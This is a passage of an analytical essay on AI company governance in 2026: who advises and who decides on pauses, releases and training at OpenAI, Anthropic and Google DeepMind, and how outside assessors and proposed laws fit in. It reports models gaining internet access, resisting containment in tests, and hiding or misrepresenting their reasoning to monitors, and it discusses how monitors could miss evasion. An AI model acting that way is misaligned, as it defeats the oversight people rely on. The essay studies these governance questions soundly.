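OpenAI's second reason to slow down was Astra, a model it was preparing for release, which had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model at that level can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

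OpenAI acted before anyone had shown that Astra was over the threshold. If it had demanded proof before acting, as the managers did on the night before Challenger's last flight, it would have carried on with Astra, and the model might have been dangerous to test by the time its testers had that proof.

OpenAI made a broader announcement on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework.

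The pause is good evidence that OpenAI's management will stop valuable work for safety reasons, at least after a public embarrassment. It tells us less about the power of the safety staff, because OpenAI did not say in the announcement who ordered the pause or whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended it. Harris also eventually took his scientists' advice on tactics, but they could not have made him take it sooner.

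One rule in the August announcement gives staff some authority. If an automatic alarm indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. It expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They do not have to show that anything dangerous is happening, and the published rule does not require them to ask leadership first. But the rule applies only to a job that is already running and has set off an alarm, so it does not let these teams stop a release because they think the safeguards are poor. OpenAI also does not say what happens if the research team thinks the alarm is false and the safety team does not.

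On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes delays to parts of the model's development and release while staff strengthened and tested its protections. The rating did not prevent release, because the framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model once it judges the safeguards sufficient. In November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both Critical for cybersecurity, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. The framework probably delayed Astra and improved its protections, but leadership still decided that those protections were good enough.

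### Safety cases and the November review

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Whoever gave the order, this pause went further than a product delay because it also held up tests that the safety staff relied on.

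On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the training is safe enough. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

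A safety case, like SUBSAFE, puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. But the protection depends on who approves it. If the manager responsible for finishing a training run also approves its safety case, the document may only record a decision he has already made. Someone outside the project has to be able to send the case back, and its author needs to know that this could happen.

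The September guidelines dealt with training. On 18 November OpenAI extended its published approach to a model's whole life, which it divided into research, internal deployment (use by its own staff) and external deployment. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. The first review is the more important addition. OpenAI's staff use its models to write code and do research, so a model with access to the company's systems could cause serious damage months before any customer sees it, without anyone having decided to release it.

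Under the Preparedness Framework, leadership already makes the final judgement about safeguards during the development of a model rated Critical, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. If the new review feeds into that judgement, OpenAI has added another opportunity to give advice, but leadership still decides. The change would be larger if the reviewers could keep a model in research until a named superior overruled them.

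| Decision | Who advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model rated High or Critical | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, though the board can reverse it |
| Further development of a model rated Critical | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, though the board can reverse it |
| Launch of the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers | OpenAI's post-mortem names nobody |
| Approval of a model's behaviour, promised in May 2025 | Testers, whose impressions now count as grounds to block | OpenAI's post-mortem names nobody |
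| Two-week training pause, August 2026 | OpenAI's announcement names nobody | OpenAI's announcement names nobody |
| Pause of a research job after a serious alarm | Nobody has to | Safety, security and research teams |

Because several of these entries are blank, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI's safety staff asked for the August pause or resisted the GPT-4o launch, and so cannot judge how often leadership follows their advice. Someone at OpenAI presumably took responsibility for each decision internally, whereas de Guingand in 1944 and Griffin in 2006 were each known to be responsible for what they decided.

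### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three denied mishandling information in an open letter on 8 October, addressed to the board's safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. They feared that OpenAI's statements about the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an evaluation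 group that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. (METR is now one of four outside groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.) Balesni, who had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Schonland would have understood the company's position, since he thought a commander would be entitled to send home scientists who reported to London without approval, but he was describing a rule that everyone knew in advance. If researchers whose job includes talking to outsiders cannot tell what they are allowed to share, their safest course is to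 say less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

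## Anthropic: a named officer and the chief executive

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, can release a model against the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a Responsible Scaling Officer also has a part in the decision. The officer's duties under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules about catastrophic risks, include approving decisions to develop or release models. The officer therefore does more than advise, but the policy contains no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

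### Two approvals

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Under the policy, the main record of a decision is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report must cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research, above all AI research. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and comments then go to Amodei and the officer, who make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any resulting plans to develop or release a model.

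After deciding, they send the decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to balance the public's interests against the shareholders'. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust had five trustees and was due to elect a majority of the board within four years. The company said it had tried to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in its success.

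| | Part in the decision | Can the plan go ahead over their objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff experts and internal reviewers | Draft and criticise the Risk Report | Yes |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves, with the chief executive | Apparently not |
| Chief executive | Approves, with the officer | No |
| Board and Trust, normally | Learn of the decision afterwards | Yes, under the policy |
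| Board and Trust, if the case leans heavily on what competitors are doing | Must both approve the Risk Report | No |

If both approvals are necessary, as the wording suggests, the officer can stop a release by withholding approval. On paper this is a stronger power than NASA engineers' sign-off, because a NASA manager can appeal a refusal to the Administrator, while Anthropic's policy names nobody who can overrule the officer. But the officer is an employee, whom Amodei can presumably replace.

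Much therefore depends on who holds the post. AI Productivity, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, had taken it over. A co-founder is harder to intimidate than a civil servant like Basil Dickins, but a chief science officer wants the research to go ahead, and the Columbia investigators had wanted NASA's technical authority to have no such interest. The officer also reviews major contracts, checks that the policy has enough resources and decides what its wording means in doubtful cases.

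The last row of the table shows the Trust's strongest power. Suppose the experts find that a new model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and management replies that a rival's model already offers the same help. If that reply plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, and either can refuse. A veto is sensible here because a company under commercial pressure will easily believe that someone else will do it anyway. However, the officer interprets the policy, so presumably the officer also judges whether the reply played a major role.

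In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Trust three smaller rights. It can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers need its approval, and it receives regular briefings. The Trust had not asked for a review by the time of the August report.

### How an objection travels

Internal comments on Risk Reports are the closest thing Anthropic has to recorded dissent. In 1942 the Defence Committee received Lord Cherwell's bombing figures without Sir Henry Tizard's objections to them. At Anthropic, an expert's criticism of a Risk Report should reach the board and the Trust together with the decision it criticised. OpenAI has published no comparable rule for its board's safety committee, which gets its briefings from management.

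The board and the Trust normally see expert criticism of a report only after Amodei and the officer have decided. Anthropic promises to seek comments but says only that it "may" use them to improve the report. Amodei and the officer can approve the report without replying to an expert who has written that its conclusion is wrong.

Staff can also report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously or by name. They can choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not work under the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company has to investigate, protect the person who made the report from retaliation and update the board every quarter. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

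This procedure covers broken rules, so it does not help an employee who accepts that Amodei and the officer followed every step but thinks they misjudged the danger. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had this kind of disagreement, since the managers who overruled them believed they had the authority to do so.

Staff can object only if they know what is in the report. Until July, Anthropic promised the full text to everyone with ordinary clearance. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a copy with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that some facts matter to the risk assessment but are too sensitive to spread through a growing company. That is reasonable, but these readers also serve as a check on the public version. Outside review becomes compulsory if the models are capable enough and the public version leaves out too much for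 a reader to judge its conclusions. Anthropic expects staff who have seen the full text to complain about such omissions, and fewer staff can now do so.

### What changed in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* worked mainly by rules of the form "if a model can do this, we must have that safeguard". Version 2.2, from May 2025, already allowed some flexibility. If the company could not put a required safeguard in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime, whatever its competitors did.

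Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new version stopped listing the exact safeguards that future models would need and instead described the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. It also introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals against which the company grades itself.

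Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have the risks under control, and it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. The most likely situation is between these two, with several companies close together and nobody sure how good the others' safeguards are. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

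Anthropic's main argument for the change was that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, gave another argument in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which concluded that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises the company would not follow in practice. GovAI valued the new reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

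The case against the change is that a promise made in advance is useful because it binds people when they would rather not keep it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) wrote that he wanted companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular model should not count. He accepted that a company may sometimes loosen its rules on good evidence, but wanted a much higher bar for doing so when a release is pending.

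The rewrite probably also weakened the officer, although his approval is still required. Under the old rules, an officer who thought the protections too weak could point to the threshold and the missing safeguard, and Amodei would have had to break or change a published rule to proceed. Under the new rules, the officer has to persuade Amodei that the model's risks outweigh its benefits, which is the sort of argument that engineers at Morton Thiokol lost in half an hour, and Amodei can also take competitors' behaviour into account.

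### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its assessors had found it significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the previous Risk Report. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the document that reports a model's test results, that this large increase in capability had "led us to decide not to make it generally available". Instead, a limited set of partners would use it to defend computer systems.

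The test results and internal comments went to the Responsible Scaling Officer for a determination, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a summary of the card. But in a statement quoted in *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the company said its decision to withhold the model from the public "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The concern was hacking, and the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its change log shows no sign that it had one in April either.

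One side in that discussion took the sentence to mean that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous model. The other took it to mean only that the model posed a specific danger that the policy did not cover. The second reading is closer to the text, but it is not very reassuring, because Anthropic had an elaborate procedure for deciding on dangerous releases and still made one of its most important decisions of the year on grounds outside it. If Amodei had wanted to sell the model to everyone, the officer could have refused to approve the release, but could not have cited a threshold as the reason.

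The decision is good evidence that Anthropic will give up sales because of a danger, but much weaker evidence of the officer's authority, since a power to refuse matters only when somebody wants to go ahead. The policy does not oblige Anthropic to publish the internal comments, so outsiders may never learn whether any assessor recommended a wider release or no release. Some outsiders see more than the public does. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of the February report, drew on a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version.

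There was also a dispute about timing. When Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company was late, because some partners had the model well before 7 April. The best defence its author could imagine was that the public deployment began that day, when about forty more organisations got access, but the author thought this distinction unprincipled. The delay seems to have done no harm, but it shows that the deadline depends on how the officer interprets "publicly deploy".

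Anthropic's staff had started using an early version of the model on 24 February, after a review of its behaviour and 42 days before the announcement. By the time of its risk update, Anthropic was using the model heavily for coding and generating data. The current policy requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks than earlier ones. Staff starting to use the model does not begin the 30-day period.

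### Model 2 and the threshold for automated research

The August Risk Report disclosed a model, which it calls Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to release. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the company had also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low.

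The promises about delay and the rule on compulsory outside review apply only to models that count as "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace, probably because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

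In July Anthropic clarified that the overall pace of progress has to rise for a model to cross the threshold this way. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut the year's gain from 9 times to 3, and AI tools brought it back to 9. The tools would have doubled that year's progress, since two years at 3 times also make 9, but the model would not meet this test because the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic argues that a steady pace gives less cause to expect a runaway acceleration. That is a fair argument about one kind of danger, but under this rule a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without triggering the extra protections.

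thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. He also expects these companies to act cautiously about a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the line, and he thought their release decisions so far had been good ones. At NASA, Lawrence Mulloy waived a constraint on shuttle launches six times without his superiors knowing. Amodei and the officer cannot do quite that, because they can only propose changes to the policy. The board must approve them after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic must publish them.

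The same report revealed a failure that approving a model before release may not prevent. In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026 the filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Someone also has to check that safeguards are operating everywhere. The US Navy's submarine safety programme has a separate office for such audits. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic did at least publish the failure, whereas Larnder's rules at Coastal Command would have kept it from outsiders.

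### Staff doubts in November 2026

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, said that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit first.

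Two dozen sources are not enough to show how common these views are, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the sources described test results as well as fears, and neither company disputed in its reply that staff had such doubts. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

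Anthropic is right to review a model before staff may use it, since a model can do damage even if it has no customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on this review, which may now matter more than the decision to release. An employee who wants to stop training altogether has a harder task, because the policy normally leaves that decision to Amodei and the officer.

Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The staff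 may have helped bring about these decisions, but Anthropic had already mentioned the training delay in its reply to Axios. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news.

Amodei announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposed legislation. He called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Some of the people who spoke to Axios already doubt that anyone can. Anthropic plans a further framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That framework could be used to settle who can call for a halt in training and who must respond.

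### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on committees where Anthropic relies on an officer. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework required a governance body to approve the response plan when a model came close to a dangerous capability. The framework gave three examples: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If the model reached the dangerous level, a governance body had to accept the safety case before general release. An executive in a hurry would find it harder to pressure a whole council than one officer, and a council can combine kinds of expertise that no single person has. But it can be harder to tell who was responsible for a council's decision. If a release went wrong, the public would know which Anthropic post-holders had to approve it, whereas a council's members could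 each say that the decision was collective.

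## Outside assessors inside AI companies and proposals for a government veto

Everyone who approves a release at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind works for the company that built the model, except for a few directors and trustees. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine some of its work from inside the company, and Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block training it considered too risky.

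### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, Sam Altman matched a pledge by Anthropic and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access matters. Outside testers usually received a model shortly before its release, too late to catch a problem that arose much earlier in development, as the Hugging Face problem did. Much of the danger also depends on things that testers can't see in a finished model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it.

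On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; METR, an evaluation group; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

| Assessor | Question | What it may examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and records, monitoring systems |
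| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behaviour, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for reward? | A handful of models and their written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Can a study of a model's internals help to monitor and correct a training run? | The internals of models in training |

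METR sets its own priorities within the run it is studying. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work but considered all four good choices.

The amount of material an assessor sees matters most when a fault is rare. If a model tries to evade its monitors in one training episode out of 10,000, an assessor who examines 3,000 episodes at random has a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one attempt. The assessor would need to examine about 30,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance. If OpenAI picked the episodes, finding no attempts would be even weaker evidence that none occurred.

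### The terms

Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site from early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they can request more access as they go, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says it will publish its requests and identify those OpenAI declined. It also wrote that the arrangement was not comparable to employee-like access.

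OpenAI approves Transluce's staff in advance and can screen them for conflicts of interest. It pays for their computing but not for their work. OpenAI's protocol also provides for disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which normally limit how soon people can move between an assessor and the company it assesses. Such rules are relevant here because, according to a report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

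Conversations with employees are more restricted. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI has approved a list of people Apollo Research can talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to talk to people not on the list.

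An employee who is not on the list therefore cannot discuss an unwelcome finding with Apollo Research in any detail without the company learning of it. Employees can at least see from the list whom they may talk to. This was apparently unclear before October, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak. By his account, the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If a researcher mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the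 right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from a report, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce also controls its own text, subject to similar redactions, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These models include the ones that most worried the employees who spoke to Axios in November.

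OpenAI also wants time to act before the public reads a report. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's September principles for assessors included time to fix findings before publication, and the November protocol provides for disclosure periods. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company's tests are poor.

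Transluce takes disputes about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This may be the most valuable of the terms, because the committee can halt a release but otherwise relies heavily on management for information.

None of the four assessors appears to have the power to delay or stop a training run or a release, so OpenAI could release a model even if an assessor advised against it. The assessors can influence OpenAI through its board and through publication. Publication can be effective, since a METR report on how Anthropic was using AI to speed up its research led to calls for new regulation.

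### Compared with a wartime section

| | Operational research section | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Usually years | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Access to records | Those of the operations room | Selected material, with further requests up to OpenAI |
| Access to people | Daily contact with officers and crews | Apollo Research talks to approved employees |
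| Reports to | The commander-in-chief, in Blackett's scheme | The public, and in Transluce's case the board's committee |
| Publication | Only with the commander's permission | The assessor's own report, after redactions |
| Power to stop anything | None | Apparently none |

The wartime scientists had better access than the assessors but less freedom to publish. Larnder's rules at Coastal Command required scientists to rewrite a report for outsiders so that readers could not infer the command's failings. OpenAI cannot require this of Apollo Research, but it can remove the evidence for an unfavourable conclusion, which readers must then take on trust.

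The short stay may matter as much as the formal terms. Schonland thought an adviser had to be on first-name terms with his colleagues. A team that leaves after six weeks is unlikely to get to know the staff that well, or to hear the casual remarks from which a scientist learns which records to ask for. Von Arx made a similar point when she told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

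OpenAI had reason to start cautiously because its unreleased models are valuable and nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and Transluce intends to return in early 2027 with broader access.

### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies admit evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China. In November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and audits, and accept evaluators with employee-like access. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

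Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The purpose is to keep human judgement in a process that could otherwise keep accelerating as each model speeds up work on its successor.

The wait slows fast development proportionally more than slow development. If a company needs 180 days to get from one model to a much stronger one, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 50% longer. If AI cuts the work to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. The company could complete only about four such steps a year, however fast its research became. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26.

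The length of the wait also limits what anyone can check. A six-week assessment like Transluce's would fit into 60 days but not into 14, and Apollo Research's four months would not fit into 90 days. Anthropic's current wait would leave time for little more than a first look unless assessors started before the model was finished, as Apollo Research wants to.

### OpenAI's shared thresholds

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI called for common limits on how far future systems can exceed human abilities. Under the proposal, developers would have to show at each threshold that they had adequate safeguards before going further (ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The thresholds would move as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model.

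OpenAI proposes to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gives every correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions give a lower score. Companies can compare scores only if they use the same text and divide it into words, or parts of words, in the same way. Perplexity is also a poor guide to danger by itself, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

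OpenAI did not settle where the first threshold should lie, what evidence would be enough to pass it, who would review that evidence, or who could order a pause. If each company reviewed its own evidence, the arrangement would resemble OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which leadership judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, except that every company would have to make the judgement at the same point. A common threshold would still help, because a company that holds back alone loses ground to its competitors. But an agreement among competitors to hold back could conflict with antitrust law, which is one reason to prefer legislation.

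### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, for example by writing rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow.

Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model, and Sacks expected it eventually to cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $50 million today would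 cost about $1.6 million in ten years. Legislators could deal with this by adding a revenue test, as California has done by applying its heavier duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture, and replied that the company had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". The terms of the November plan are a better answer, since a sceptic has no reason to accept that assurance. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably ask for a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting states to be free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply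 with the new rules.

A slowdown could still suit a company that is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He objects to Amodei's influence, not to regulation, and his objection is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to write the thresholds.

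Sacks also argued in September that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). That is true, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused some of their work. But the 14-day wait Anthropic adopted on its own is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. The difference roughly indicates how much further Anthropic would go if its competitors had to follow.

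Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans but might move after the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, could still veto a bill.

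### What the law requires now

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to explain how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively themselves. They must also describe the internal practices that ensure they follow their published framework. The act does not specify who should make decisions about release or internal use, or give safety teams a vote. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the office cannot stop that use. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have these duties.

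New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. Even under the original text, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general would have had to challenge that judgement in court.

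The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. This is the closest any of the three comes to an official veto. However, developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, so it would usually act after Europeans had started using the model. It also has much less power over a model that an American company uses only internally.

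The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, deals more directly with responsibility inside a company. Signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead, and must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking those risks. Apollo Research (2026) notes that they must include a safety margin when judging whether risks are acceptable, and test models in ways that make it harder for a model to hide its abilities. The code leaves the release decision with the company, so the company's safety staff can remain advisers.

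### Advisers inside, a veto outside

If an official body held a veto over releases, a company's safety team would not need one. The team could measure a model's abilities, record its doubts and recommend what to do, while the body decided whether the remaining risk to the public was acceptable. Team members would not have to overrule the managers who set their pay, and the body, unlike the team, would answer to an elected government. A similar arrangement at Bomber Command would have let the scientists send their findings to ministers without giving the scientists power over the campaign.

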